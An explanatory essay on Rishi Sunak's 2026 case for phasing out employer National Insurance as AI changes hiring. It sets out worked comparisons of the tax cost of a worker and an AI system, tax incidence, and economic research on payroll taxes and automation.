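# Rishi Sunak's case for taxing jobs less as AI changes hiring

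## What Sunak argued and how National Insurance works

National Insurance is a British tax on earnings from work. Employees pay one part out of their wages, and employers pay a separate, usually larger part on top. This employer National Insurance is the UK's main payroll tax on employers. In March 2026 Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, argued in The Times that the tax may encourage firms to use artificial intelligence instead of workers. An employer owes National Insurance on an employee's pay but owes no equivalent tax when it gives the same work to an AI system. In April Sunak proposed abolishing National Insurance over time and taxing company profits more instead.

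Sunak made his argument when the job market for young people was weak. Rachel Reeves, then the Labour chancellor, put youth unemployment at over 16% that March, and eleven months earlier the government had sharply raised employer National Insurance. Labour's Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and John Healey became chancellor.

### The column in The Times

City AM's *Sunak urges rethink on taxing jobs as AI begins to reshape hiring* reported his argument that employers face an immediate National Insurance cost when they hire but no matching charge when they deploy AI, and that this gap could matter more as more businesses adopt the technology. In March, Sunak called for a rethink of how Britain taxes jobs. The idea of a specific replacement tax came a month later.

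The column also covered more than tax. HRD's *The career ladder is disappearing. Are taxes making it worse?*, written for human resources managers, places it in The Sunday Times, the sister paper for which Sunak writes regularly. According to HRD, he cited research by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson showing a 16% decline in entry-level hiring in the American professions most exposed to AI. He recommended apprenticeships, arguing that they teach people how a job gets done, whereas AI systems have already absorbed the textbook theory. He also compared AI literacy to a driving licence.

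Sunak wrote that people are far more likely to lose a job to somebody who uses AI than to AI itself. If he is right, the main remedy is training rather than lower taxes on jobs, because an employer pays the same National Insurance on a worker who uses AI well as on an equally paid one who does not. The tax gap matters where software replaces a hire altogether or lets a smaller team do the work of a larger one.

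Sunak also wants firms to adopt AI quickly. *Rishi Sunak is giving advice to CEOs on AI* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in the same month he told a room of chief executives in Birmingham that speed of adoption is "everything". He wants firms to use AI to make their staff more productive, and he wants a tax system that doesn't reward them for doing without staff.

Sunak also complained in the column that official labour market figures often come too late to catch changes in hiring and job design. On 17 March, in *Mais Lecture 2026*, Reeves (2026) had announced an AI Economics Institute to monitor AI's effects on productivity and labour markets, modelled on the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems. Sunak backed the plan but said the institute would need live data from job markets and technology firms. He had been at an event at Stanford on the same day as the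 lecture, and the Hoover Institution (2026) reported that speakers on both panels there worried that official statistics would not appear fast enough to guide policy. The speakers included Brynjolfsson and Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory.

City AM added its own background to Sunak's remarks, and a quick reader could easily credit it to him. The newspaper said employer National Insurance raises more than £100bn a year. It also cited a British Standards Institution survey in which 41% of businesses said AI was enabling them to cut headcount, and nearly a third said they now consider AI before hiring a person. City AM also made the comparison with Denmark and New Zealand, which tax jobs much less and rely more on income or consumption taxes. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) had cited the same two countries in an article of 17 March.

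### The Newsnight proposal

In April Sunak turned the suggestion into a proposal, telling the BBC's Newsnight that Britain should abolish National Insurance "over time" and replace it with taxes on corporate profits (Islam, *AI is flattening the jobs market for young people, says Sunak*). He argued that profits could support the extra tax because AI would make companies more productive.

The Independent's *Sunak suggests scrapping national insurance to support young people* (2026) gives the fullest version of Sunak's comparison between employing a person and using an AI agent, which is software that carries out a string of tasks with little supervision. An employer pays a person's wage plus "a significant incremental cost" in National Insurance and other employment charges, while a business using an AI agent pays for the software but "doesn't have to bear any of those costs". Sunak said chief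 executives were privately telling him that "flat is the new up", meaning they expect to grow without adding many staff. He named law, accountancy and the creative industries as fields where young people were finding it harder to get started.

Sunak's second argument in the interview is about public revenue and doesn't depend on the tax gap. If AI reduces employment or wages, a state that relies on taxing work will collect less, even if taxes such as National Insurance did nothing to encourage the change. Sunak said many countries would have to find that money elsewhere.

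It is less clear how much of National Insurance he would remove. His example concerns the employer's contribution, but reports of the proposal refer to National Insurance as a whole. There is a case for including the employee's part. Progress' *Britain needs a new tax settlement for the age of AI* argues that employers must in effect compensate workers for income tax and employee National Insurance as well, so all of these taxes make people more expensive to employ. But abolishing both parts would cost the government far more than abolishing one, and employers do not pay the employee's part as a separate charge on top of wages.

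Sunak returned to the theme in a later interview with The House, a magazine about Parliament, saying governments could rebalance the tax system to favour labour. He also gave two reasons why AI might break the historical pattern in which new technology eventually creates more jobs than it destroys. The first was that AI is spreading faster, so job losses may pile up before new occupations appear. According to figures quoted in *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026), electricity took about 70 years to reach 100 million users, the internet took seven years, and ChatGPT took two months. User counts are only a loose guide to the effect on jobs, since signing up for a chatbot is much quicker than reorganising a law firm around one. The second reason was that workers displaced by earlier technologies could move to fields those technologies hadn't affected, and AI may leave fewer such fields. Sunak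 called "this time it's different" dangerous words, and said only that the scenario was plausible enough to prepare for.

### Sunak's paid roles

Sunak advises two companies that sell AI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and one bank, Goldman Sachs, and gives the pay to charity. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pays him in shares. The register of MPs' interests (UK Parliament, 2026) lists 3,547 shares for the year to September 2026, worth £373,000 at the company's private valuation when the contract began, for an estimated 70 hours of work. It lists £741,735 from Microsoft for the year to October 2026, for about 96 hours. Goldman Sachs pays the most, with £1,096,544 listed for July to December 2025 alone, which the bank paid directly to charity. Sunak also donates the fee for the newspaper column, which is £28,500 a quarter according to TheyWorkForYou, a site that republishes parliamentary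 records.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), then the watchdog for former ministers' jobs, attached conditions to Sunak's Anthropic post. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) barred him from lobbying the British government for the company for two years after he left office, a period that ran to July 2026 and covered both the column and the Newsnight interview. It also limited the role to strategy, macroeconomics and geopolitics. Sunak assured the committee that he would not advise on specific UK policy and said his pay would go to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife founded. The conditions did not prevent him, as a sitting MP, from arguing about tax in a newspaper.

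AI companies' commercial interest in the swap is mixed. Cheaper human labour would make AI agents slightly harder to sell, and technology companies would pay the higher profits tax like other companies. But the swap puts no special tax on AI, and an AI company would presumably prefer that to a levy on firms that replace workers with AI. City AM reported that ministers had rejected such a levy by March. The ties seem to me a reason to check the evidence carefully, especially the private remarks of chief executives, but a poor reason to dismiss the argument.

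### From insurance to payroll tax

Employer contributions date from the National Insurance Act of 1911, which the Liberal chancellor David Lloyd George introduced. The Act set up health insurance for most manual and lower-paid workers and unemployment insurance in a few trades with unstable work, such as shipbuilding and construction. Under the health scheme a man typically paid fourpence a week, his employer threepence and the state twopence. Both schemes were recognisably insurance, because people's contributions entitled them to help when they fell ill or lost work.

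After the Second World War, Parliament extended the scheme to nearly the whole working population and added a universal pension, still funded by flat weekly contributions. Contributions gradually became a percentage of earnings, with the change completed for employees in 1975, but most benefits still did not rise with pay.

Today an employee pays National Insurance at 8% on annual earnings between £12,570 and £50,270 and 2% on anything above that. The employer pays 15% on earnings above £5,000, called the secondary threshold, with no upper limit. The self-employed pay lower rates, and no employer contributes for them. Pensions, rents and dividends are exempt from National Insurance, so unlike income tax, it falls specifically on income from work.

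National Insurance contributions are still linked to benefits, but only weakly. Most of the money goes into a National Insurance Fund that pays the state pension and a few other benefits, and some goes to the National Health Service. The Fund uses this year's contributions to pay this year's pensioners rather than investing them for each worker's retirement. The state pension depends on how many qualifying years a person has, normally 35 for a full pension, and not on how much they paid in each year. Someone on £200,000 earns no more state pension in a year than someone on £20,000. Parents of young children and people on certain benefits can build up qualifying years without paying.

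The employer's contribution is even less closely linked to a worker's entitlement. That entitlement depends on the worker's own record and doesn't rise when the employer pays more. Employers even keep paying for staff over pension age, who no longer make contributions of their own. Abolishing the employer's contribution would therefore mainly create a budget shortfall, whereas abolishing the employee's would force the government to write new rules for who qualifies for a pension.

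### Sunak's own record and the April 2025 rise

As chancellor, Sunak raised the tax he now wants to remove. In April 2022 he increased National Insurance rates by 1.25 percentage points for employers, employees and the self-employed to pay for health and social care. The employer rate rose from 13.8% to 15.05%, slightly above today's rate. To soften the change for employees, he raised the point at which they start to pay to £12,570 that July. To help small firms, he raised the Employment Allowance, which eligible employers can deduct from their yearly bill, from £4,000 to £5,000. Liz Truss's government then cancelled the rate increase, and rates fell back in November 2022.

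As prime minister, Sunak cut National Insurance for workers but not for employers. His chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, reduced the main employee rate from 12% to 10% in January 2024 and to 8% that April, while the employer rate stayed at 13.8% and the secondary threshold at £9,100. The Conservatives fought that year's election on further cuts, with abolition as a long-term ambition. They complained that Britain taxes work twice, through income tax and National Insurance. The wish to end National Insurance therefore predates Sunak's argument about AI, but his reason and his attention to what employers pay are new.

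Labour instead increased the tax on jobs. On 22 October 2024, *National Insurance Rise For Employers* (Clark, 2024) reported that the new government was considering an increase in employer contributions, and eight days later Reeves announced one in the Budget. From April 2025 the rate rose from 13.8% to 15% and the secondary threshold fell from £9,100 to £5,000. The Employment Allowance rose to £10,500, which shielded many small employers.

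The lower threshold did most of the work for low-paid staff. For an employee earning *w* pounds a year, where *w* is at least 9,100, the employer's bill before any allowance rose by

0.15(*w* − 5,000) − 0.138(*w* − 9,100) = 0.012*w* + 505.8

or roughly £506 plus 1.2% of pay. A part-time worker on £9,100 had previously cost the employer nothing in National Insurance and now cost £615, nearly 7% of the wage. On a salary of £50,000 the increase was about £1,106, or 2.2%. Employers' groups have gone on pressing for a higher threshold. In October 2026 the CBI, which represents large and small businesses, asked Healey to raise it to £6,000 and said this would create 41,000 jobs (Young (2026), in *CBI urges national insurance cut to create 41,000 youth jobs*).

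### Four claims in one argument

Sunak's case runs several claims together. Each needs its own kind of evidence, and some could be true while others are false.

1. The tax system treats a worker and an AI system differently. There is no payroll tax on software, but the true size of the gap also depends on VAT, on how corporation tax treats spending on technology, and on exemptions, including one that already frees employers from the tax on nearly all pay of workers under 21.

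2. The difference changes what employers choose. A tax gap can decide the matter only where a person and an AI system would otherwise cost about the same for the same work. If the software is far cheaper, or can't do the job, removing the tax changes nothing. Much also turns on who bears the tax in the end, since employers who recover it through lower wages face a smaller gap than the rates suggest.

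3. AI is already reducing hiring, above all of young people. In Britain this is hard to separate from other pressures on employers in the same years, among them the April 2025 tax rise itself.

4. Another tax could replace the revenue. Freelance Informer's *Would a future Chancellor of the Exchequer ever scrap Employer’s National Insurance?* opens its discussion of the Newsnight proposal by asking whether the swap is even remotely possible, given the sums. Sunak's answer relies on AI lifting company profits, and on those profits staying within reach of the British taxman.

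## The tax on a worker compared with the tax on AI

Suppose an employer can either hire somebody on £30,000 a year or buy an AI system that does the same work for £30,000 before tax. The salary is close to the median for all employees, which *Thin end of the wedge* (Cavanagh and Smith, 2026) puts at £33,000 in April 2025. Under the government's *Rates and thresholds for employers 2026 to 2027*, the employer owes National Insurance of 15% on £25,000 of the salary, which is £3,750, so the worker costs £33,750 in all.

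Employers with a pay bill above £3 million also owe the Apprenticeship Levy, which is 0.5% of the bill minus a £15,000 allowance. The levy adds £150 for this worker. Unless the worker opts out, employers must also pay at least £700 or so into a workplace pension. That money belongs to the worker, so it is closer to deferred pay than to a tax.

The £3,750 is 12.5% of the salary rather than 15% because the charge applies only to pay above the £5,000 threshold. The share rises with pay, reaching 13.75% at £60,000. It will also increase over time as wages grow, because the threshold is frozen until April 2031, according to HM Treasury's *Budget 2025 Policy Costings* (2025).

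### Who escapes the charge

Employers pay no National Insurance on the first £50,270 of pay for workers under 21 and apprentices under 25. A 20-year-old on £30,000 costs the employer £30,000, so there is no tax gap with AI. For employees who aren't apprentices, the relief ends at 21, when the minimum wage also rises from £10.85 an hour to £12.71. These two changes raise the annual cost of employing someone on the minimum wage for 37.5 hours a week from about £21,200 to about £27,800. National Insurance accounts for nearly £3,000 of the increase.

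Most graduates don't qualify for the relief. A student who starts a three-year degree at 18 is normally 21 when they finish, and many people start their first graduate job at 22 or 23, after a placement year, a master's degree or a long search. *Under-25s NIC cut risks pushing joblessness onto older workers* (Ingham, 2026) confirms that employers pay the standard rate on anyone aged 21 to 24 who isn't an apprentice, although MPs have proposed exempting everyone under 25. A law firm pays £3,750 on a 22-year-old paralegal hired in the usual way and nothing on a 22-year-old apprentice with the same salary. Apprenticeships, which Sunak recommended for what they teach, therefore already have a tax advantage.

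For small employers, the £10,500 Employment Allowance covers the tax on 2.8 workers earning £30,000. A firm with two such workers owes nothing and a firm with three owes £750, but a fourth adds the full £3,750. Large employers have also been able to claim the allowance since April 2025, according to the government's *Employment Allowance* guidance, but for a firm with hundreds of staff it is a fixed rebate that doesn't change the cost of hiring one more person. Connected companies share one allowance, and most employers that do half or more of their work in the public sector get none.

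One of the eligibility rules gives a very small company a reason to hire. A company can't claim the allowance if its only director is also the only person on whose pay it owes employer National Insurance. If a founder draws a salary of £12,570 and runs the business alone with AI tools, the company owes about £1,136 on that salary. If it hires somebody on £30,000, the combined bill would be about £4,886, but the company becomes eligible for the allowance, which reduces the bill to zero.

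Narrower reliefs cover some veterans and qualifying staff in freeports and investment zones. In those zones, employers start paying at £25,000 instead of £5,000, so they would owe £750 on the example salary.

### What the employer pays on AI

VAT at 20% adds £6,000 to a £30,000 AI subscription. A VAT-registered firm whose own sales carry VAT gets the £6,000 back by deducting it from the VAT it owes on those sales. If the supplier is abroad, as many AI companies are, the firm usually declares the VAT itself and deducts it on the same return, so the two amounts cancel out.

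VAT does not favour software over workers. A firm reclaims VAT on a software subscription but not on wages, because wages have no VAT in them. Say a law firm bills a client £40,000 plus £8,000 of VAT. If an employee did the work, the firm sends the whole £8,000 to HMRC, the tax authority. If an AI system did it, the firm has already paid £6,000 of VAT to the supplier and sends HMRC the other £2,000. Either way, the firm pays £8,000 in VAT, which the client has covered.

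Firms whose sales are exempt from VAT are an exception. They charge their customers no VAT, but they can't reclaim the VAT on what they buy to serve them. Most lending, insurance and medical care is exempt, so banks, insurers and private health providers bear much of the £6,000. They rarely bear all of it, because they can usually reclaim the part that relates to any taxable services they sell and to some of their business with customers overseas. Very small firms can have the same problem, because a business with taxable sales below £90,000 a year need not register for VAT and can't reclaim any unless it does.

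Exempt firms therefore have a tax reason to do work in-house. An insurer that builds an AI tool with its own engineers pays employer National Insurance on their salaries and no VAT on their work, though it still pays VAT on the computing power it rents.

Corporation tax does little to change the comparison, because a company deducts wages, employer National Insurance and software subscriptions from its profits in the same way. The government left the main rate at 25% in the November 2025 Budget, as the accountancy firm KPMG (2025) reported. At that rate, tax relief cuts both costs by a quarter, to about £25,310 for the worker and £22,500 for the subscription, so the worker still costs 12.5% more. The ratio would be the same for a small company paying 19%, or for a large bank, whose combined rate on profits goes up to 31% from January 2027 to March 2028, according to EY's *Autumn Budget 2026*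 (2026).

A firm that buys its own servers to run AI comes under different rules, because tax law normally spreads the cost of equipment over many years. The standard annual deduction in 2026–27 is 14% of the equipment's remaining value. Robb Ferguson's *Autumn Budget 2025* explains that a relief called full expensing lets a company deduct the entire price of most new equipment at once. On £30,000 of servers, full expensing cuts the first year's tax by £7,500, compared with £1,050 under the standard deduction. Healey kept full expensing in his October 2026 Budget. BDO's *How will the 2026 Budget affect your plans?* (2026) reports that he also raised a partial first-year write-off from 40% to 50%, starting in January 2027, and cut the standard deduction to 12% from April.

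Full expensing lets a company deduct the full cost of servers in the year it buys them, just as it deducts wages in the year the work is done, so it mostly doesn't subsidise machines relative to workers. But a company that borrows to buy the servers can normally deduct the interest too, which gives the equipment a tax advantage over wages. Few employers own the hardware behind the AI they use, so these rules matter more to companies that run data centres.

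AI suppliers pay corporation tax on profits, payroll taxes on staff and, for data centres in Britain, business rates. A supplier with most of its staff and profits abroad pays much of this tax to other governments. Suppliers already allow for these taxes in the subscription price, so the taxes add nothing to the employer's £30,000.

### The bills for a law firm and an insurer

This example compares the two options for a law firm that reclaims all its VAT and an insurer that reclaims none. The worker is over 21 and not an apprentice, and both firms have used up their Employment Allowance on other staff.

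| | Law firm | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Employer National Insurance | £3,750 | £3,750 |
| **Cost of the worker** | **£33,750** | **£33,750** |
| AI price before VAT | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| VAT the firm can't reclaim | £0 | £6,000 |
| **Cost of the AI** | **£30,000** | **£36,000** |

The law firm saves £3,750 by choosing the AI system, exactly as Sunak's argument implies. The insurer saves £2,250 by choosing the worker.

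A firm that can reclaim no VAT, like the insurer, pays more tax on AI than on an employee whenever the two cost the same before tax, whether that cost is £30,000 or any other amount. Employer National Insurance is always less than 15% of a salary, because the first £5,000 is exempt, whereas VAT is 20% of the whole price. If the insurer could reclaim 37.5% of its VAT, it would still pay £3,750, the same as the National Insurance on a £30,000 salary. If it could reclaim more than that, AI would be cheaper than the employee.

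In practice, AI will rarely cost the same as a salary. With no tax on either, an employer would prefer the AI system to the worker if it cost less than £30,000. National Insurance raises that limit to £33,750 for the law firm, which would choose a system priced between those two figures only because of tax. The insurer's limit is £28,125, because 20% VAT brings that price to £33,750. The insurer would reject a system priced between £28,125 and £30,000 only because of tax. At £5,000, AI would be much cheaper than the worker for both firms, whatever the tax rules.

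If the candidate is 20, or an apprentice under 25, the law firm has no tax reason to prefer either option, and the insurer's limit drops to £25,000.

### The Progress comparison

In February, the Labour-aligned group Progress (2026) published another measure of the gap. It compared the 20% VAT on an AI agent with the average "tax wedge" on a worker, which was 31.4% in 2025. The tax wedge is income tax plus employee and employer National Insurance, as a share of what the worker costs the employer.

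Progress gives no source for the 31.4%. The OECD's *Overview* of labour taxes in 38 mostly rich countries, published two months later, puts the British wedge slightly higher, at 32.4%. This consists of 15.4 points of income tax, 4.9 of employee National Insurance and 12.0 of employer National Insurance, which do not sum exactly to the total because of rounding. The figure is for a single worker without children who earns the average wage as the OECD defines it. In Britain that was about £56,000 in 2025, as Cavanagh and Smith point out, well above even the £39,000 median for full-time staff.

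The tax wedge is smaller on a £30,000 salary. The worker pays £3,486 in income tax and £1,394 in employee National Insurance, and the employer pays £3,750 in employer National Insurance. The total tax is £8,630, or 25.6% of the £33,750 the employer spends on salary and National Insurance.

The two percentages also have different bases. VAT is 20% of the price before tax, whereas the wedge is a share of a cost that includes tax. On the same basis as the wedge, VAT is £6,000 out of £36,000, or 16.7%. The 11.4-point gap in the Progress article then becomes about 9 points for the insurer (25.6% against 16.7%). The law firm reclaims its VAT, so its gap is the full 25.6 points. Reclaimable VAT therefore strengthens the article's case for most firms.

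But the insurer's actual bills include less tax on the worker than on AI, the opposite of what these figures suggest. The difference arises because the wedge includes £4,880 of tax that the worker pays out of the £30,000 salary. The salary is already part of the employer's costs, so adding this tax would count it twice.

Progress includes it, arguing that employers must compensate workers for these taxes. The worker here takes home just under £25,120. If all the taxes disappeared and the worker accepted the same take-home pay, the employer could fill the job for that sum instead of £33,750. That saving is the most the employer could gain without cutting take-home pay. The actual gain depends on who ultimately bears the taxes, which the wedge doesn't measure.

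The Progress comparison includes the £4,880 of tax on the worker's income but no tax on the AI supplier's income, because the OECD leaves corporation tax and consumption taxes out of the wedge. If the supplier made a £6,000 profit on the subscription and paid British corporation tax at 25%, it would owe £1,500, and its shareholders might later owe tax on dividends. The rest of the £30,000 would go to chipmakers, power companies and engineers, who also pay taxes, though often in other countries.

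Progress is probably right that the British government collects more from £30,000 spent on a salary than from £30,000 spent on AI, especially when the AI comes from abroad. This supports Sunak's warning about public revenue, but it doesn't show whether a worker or AI is cheaper for an employer.

Denmark, one of the two countries that City AM compared with Britain, taxes labour less than Britain on one measure and more on another. Danish employers pay only 0.7% of labour costs in social contributions, against 12.0% in Britain. But Denmark's total wedge is 35.8%, higher than Britain's, because Danish workers pay so much income tax. On the Progress measure, Denmark would have the stronger tax incentive to automate. New Zealand is low on both measures, with no employer contribution and a wedge of 20.8%.

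Britain doesn't tax work especially heavily by the wider measure either. Its tax wedge rose by 2.45 percentage points in 2025, the biggest increase in the OECD, partly because National Insurance went up that April, but it was still below the OECD average of 35.1%.

### Where "no equivalent tax" holds

Sunak's claim is literally correct, because no British tax in 2026–27 charges firms for using AI in the way that National Insurance charges them for employing people. The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) describes a think-tank study of one possible tax, on tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process.

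The claim is most accurate about what employers pay in the fields Sunak named on Newsnight. Law, accountancy and creative firms mostly sell services that carry VAT, and they recruit many graduates over 21, so all but the smallest face the full £3,750 gap. The claim is wrong for an insurer that can reclaim little VAT, for a shop hiring 19-year-olds, and for most start-ups taking on their first two employees at this salary.

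A law firm also avoids employer National Insurance if it gives the work to a genuine freelancer, an outsourcing company in India or conventional software instead of AI. British firms have had this reason to avoid employing people for decades, and AI adds to the tasks they can get done without employees.

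## What economic theory says about payroll taxes and automation

An employer choosing between a person and an AI system compares what each charges for the same amount of work, with tax included. Automating the task saves money when

*p*(1 + *v*) / *a* < *w*(1 + *n*) / *b*

On the left, *p* is the yearly price of the AI before tax, *v* is any VAT the firm can't reclaim, as a share of that price, and *a* is how much usable work the AI does in a year. On the right, *w* is the worker's salary, *n* is employer National Insurance as a share of that salary, and *b* is how much work the person does. *p* should include the cost of the time other staff spend checking the AI's output.

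Suppose a law firm that reclaims its VAT can buy an AI system for £32,000 that does exactly as much as one worker. Without a payroll tax, the worker would earn £30,000 and keep the job. Employer National Insurance currently adds £3,750 to the cost of employing someone on that salary. If the salary stays the same, the worker costs £33,750 and the firm buys the AI system.

### Who bears the tax

The salary may not stay the same. If employers across the market respond to the tax by paying less, workers bear part of it, even though employers send the whole sum to HMRC. Economists call this final division of the burden tax incidence. If three quarters of the £3,750 comes out of wages, the worker costs the law firm about £30,940, which is less than the AI, and keeps the job. (The tax bill would also shrink a little as the salary fell, which helps the worker slightly more.)

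In the textbook model of a competitive labour market, workers bear a share of the tax equal to

*D* / (*D* + *S*)

where *D* is the percentage by which employers cut the work they buy when its cost rises by 1%, and *S* is the percentage by which people cut the work they offer when pay falls by 1%. If *D* is 1.5 and *S* is 0.5, workers bear three quarters. A tax of 12.5% then lowers pay by about 9.4% and the amount of work done by about 4.7%, so passing the tax on to workers doesn't make it harmless to employment.

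A good substitute for workers makes employers more sensitive to labour costs, which raises *D*. If AI tripled *D* to 4.5, workers would bear 90% of the tax. Employers would face very little of the gap that Sunak describes, but only because pay had fallen. Pay adjusts slowly because employers rarely cut salaries and more often hold back pay rises. A sudden tax increase like the one in April 2025 therefore falls mostly on employers at first.

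Incidence also limits what abolishing employer National Insurance could achieve. With the tax in place, a worker who earns £30,000 today costs the firm £33,750. If the government abolished the tax and the firm kept the whole saving, the worker would cost £30,000, less than the £32,000 AI system. But if three quarters of the saving went into higher pay, the worker would cost about £32,810, and the firm would still choose the AI.

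Employers can't pass a payroll tax on to minimum-wage staff by cutting their pay. A full-time worker aged 21 or over on the minimum wage costs about £27,800, of which about £24,800 is pay. If an AI system could do the same work for £26,000, the worker would keep the job without the tax but lose it with the tax, because the employer can't legally cut pay to close the gap. The employer might instead cut hours or training, or charge customers more. The minimum wage also makes a tax cut more effective at protecting these jobs, because an employer whose wages are set by law rather than by competition for staff doesn't need to share the saving with workers.

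### How long the tax matters as AI gets cheaper

If the law firm bears the whole tax, National Insurance changes its choice only while the AI costs between £30,000 and £33,750. As AI gets cheaper, its cost may stay in that range only briefly. If the full cost of having AI do the task halves every year, it falls from £33,750 to £30,000 in about two months, so the tax makes the firm automate about two months earlier. If the cost falls by only 10% a year, the firm automates about 13 months earlier. If lower wages offset three quarters of the tax, these periods shrink to about two weeks and three and a half months, respectively.

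The slower case may be closer to many firms' experience. The price of an AI subscription can fall quickly while the cost of checking the work, reorganising a team and dealing with mistakes barely falls. If progress stalled while the AI still cost £32,000, the tax would continue for years to determine whether a firm chose the worker or the AI.

On this reasoning, the tax mostly affects when a firm automates a task, and much less often whether it does. A short delay can still matter to workers, because a firm that skips one year's graduate intake may not hire those graduates later.

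### AI that makes workers more productive

AI can also raise *b*, the amount one person gets done. Say a paralegal costs £33,750 a year and reviews 450 contracts, at £75 each. With an AI tool that costs £3,750 a year, the paralegal reviews 900, and the cost falls to about £42 a contract. If the firm passes on the saving, it needs more paralegals if clients order more than twice as many reviews, and fewer if they order less than twice as many.

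A payroll tax cut makes the paralegal cheaper to employ in both cases, while a tax on AI makes the tool more expensive even where it would have led the firm to hire. That favours Sunak's approach, because a tax authority can't easily tell which kind of software a firm has bought.

*The Turing Trap* (2022) argues that American taxes push firms towards replacing workers rather than making them more productive. It cites lower effective tax rates on plant and equipment than on labour, and a top federal rate in 2021 of 37% on earnings but 20% on long-term capital gains. The difference in rates favours methods that use fewer people, but tools that help workers are also capital and get the same tax treatment as tools that replace them. The top rate on an investor's capital gains also bears only indirectly on a manager's choice about a particular task.

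### An American estimate

The most detailed attempt to measure the bias is *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020). They built a model of the American economy, estimated the taxes on labour and capital, and calculated what would happen under different rates. They did not observe firms responding to a tax change.

In the model, tasks range from those best suited to machines to those best suited to people, and firms automate up to the point where the two cost the same. Automating a task at that point saves a firm almost nothing but still displaces the worker, which is called "so-so" automation. A tax advantage for machines leads firms to automate further, including tasks that people would do more cheaply if both faced the same tax.

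They put the effective tax on labour at 25.5% of what a worker costs. This combines payroll taxes, income tax and an allowance for workplace benefits that workers value at less than their cost. It rises to 33.5% if lost welfare payments count as a tax on taking a job. They calculated the effective tax rate on equipment and software by comparing the return a company earns on an investment with the return its investors keep after tax. This rate fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. More generous write-offs explain about half of the fall up to the 2010s.

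Acemoglu and colleagues then worked out the rates that would raise the same revenue at the least cost to welfare. In simplified notation, their formulas for the tax on capital, *K*, and on labour, *L*, are

*K* / (1 − *K*) = *m* / *e*

*L* / (1 − *L*) = *m* / *h* − *f*(1 − *m*)

Here *e* and *h* measure how strongly the supplies of capital and labour, respectively, respond to tax, and *m* rises with the government's need for money. The last term, *f*, stands for flaws in the labour market that leave too few people in work even without taxes. The authors set *e* at 0.65, *h* at 0.7 and *f* at 0.15. They base the value of *f* on evidence that workers who lose a job typically suffer lasting earnings losses of between 5% and 25%. With these values, the best tax rate is 26.65% on capital and 18.22% on labour. The labour rate is lower mainly because of *f*, since *e* and *h* are nearly equal.

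Moving from the tax system of the 2010s to these rates would increase employment by 4.02% and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1%. The gain in overall welfare would be much smaller, equivalent to 0.38% more consumption.

The study also compares three ways to spend the same amount of money, starting from the tax system of 2000.

| Reform | Labour tax | Tax on equipment and software | Change in employment | Cost per extra job |
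|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax cuts actually made by the mid-2010s | 25.5% | 10% | +1.01% | $162,851 |
| Labour tax cut alone | 21.09% | 20% | +3.56% | $45,954 |
| Labour tax cut with a higher capital tax | 18.22% | 26.65% | +5.06% | $32,378 |

The last row is the nearest to Sunak's swap, and it creates the most jobs for the money.

### What carries over to Britain

The American estimate of a 25.5% tax rate on labour is a fair match for Britain, where the tax wedge on a £30,000 salary is almost the same. But like the wedge, it overstates the gap in the employer's own costs.

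The theory on capital fits Sunak's plan less well, because he wants to tax company profits and Britain has full expensing. At a corporation tax rate of 25%, a company that spends £100,000 on servers gets £25,000 off its tax bill at once and later pays a quarter of what the servers earn. The government in effect puts up a quarter of the money and takes a quarter of the proceeds, so the company earns the same percentage return on its own £75,000 as it would with no corporation tax. That percentage would be the same at a 40% rate. If the company borrows to buy the servers, a higher rate increases its tax advantage.

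A rise in corporation tax could therefore bring in money while doing little to discourage automation. Any benefit to workers would come mostly from the cut in National Insurance. To raise the tax on capital itself, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest combining higher corporate taxes with smaller write-offs. In Britain, that would mean cutting back full expensing.

The best tax on capital also depends heavily on *e*. Eric Zwick's comment, published with the study, cites estimates of between 6 and 14, about ten to twenty times the study's figure. Setting *e* to 6 and leaving *m* unchanged cuts the best capital tax from about 27% to just under 4%. Those estimates come from temporary tax breaks and may exaggerate the long-run response. According to the study, the American system would still be biased against labour if *e* were 1. Lawrence Katz, in another comment, worried that the true value could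 be above 1 because capital can move abroad. That concern is at least as serious for Britain, a smaller economy that buys much of its AI from foreign companies.

Katz also pointed to French research in which automation increased employment in industries facing international competition, though not in others. A British firm that holds back from automating may lose customers to foreign competitors that automate.

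Rapid progress in AI weakens another part of the argument. The claim that automating one more task brings little gain holds when cost has kept firms from automating it. If they were instead waiting for technology that could do the task at all, the gain may be large when it arrives. An AI system that becomes able to draft a contract for a few pounds, for example, is not so-so automation. The study acknowledges that its argument for restricting automation might fail in such cases.

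The 4.02% employment gain also can't serve as a forecast for Britain. The calculation uses American data from before generative AI spread, and it treats all workers as one group, so it can't show what would happen to school leavers or graduates.

### The case for leaving AI untaxed

According to one of the best-known results in tax theory, the imbalance Sunak objects to may belong in a well-designed tax system. In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax the things firms buy to produce other things, even when it must use taxes that distort people's choices elsewhere.

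The reason is that taxing AI can waste output. Suppose the tax leads a firm to keep a worker who costs £33,750 on a task that a £30,000 system could do equally well. If there is full employment, another employer would pay £33,750 for that worker's time. The economy therefore loses £3,750 of output, some of which the government could have collected and given to people who need it. The government does better to let firms produce as cheaply as they can and to tax what people earn and spend.

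A payroll tax is compatible with this principle because it applies to work in general rather than to one way of doing a task. Refunding VAT on business purchases also fits it. The insurer that can't reclaim VAT on its AI is an exception, and the usual remedy would be to refund the insurer rather than charge the law firm.

Much depends on what happens to workers after AI replaces them. If they soon find equally good jobs, automation has freed them for other valuable work. If they spend a year unemployed, the economy loses their output, and £33,750 overstates what it would have given up by keeping them in the old job. In the American model, *f* represents this second possibility. Acemoglu and colleagues otherwise accept the Diamond and Mirrlees result, and find no reason to restrict automation once taxes on labour and capital are at their best levels. They argue that American taxes are far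 from those levels.

### When economists favour a robot tax

The Diamond and Mirrlees proof assumes the government can tax each kind of worker at a different rate. In practice, income tax depends on how much people earn, not on whether their work is easy to automate. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) shows that this limitation can justify taxing machines.

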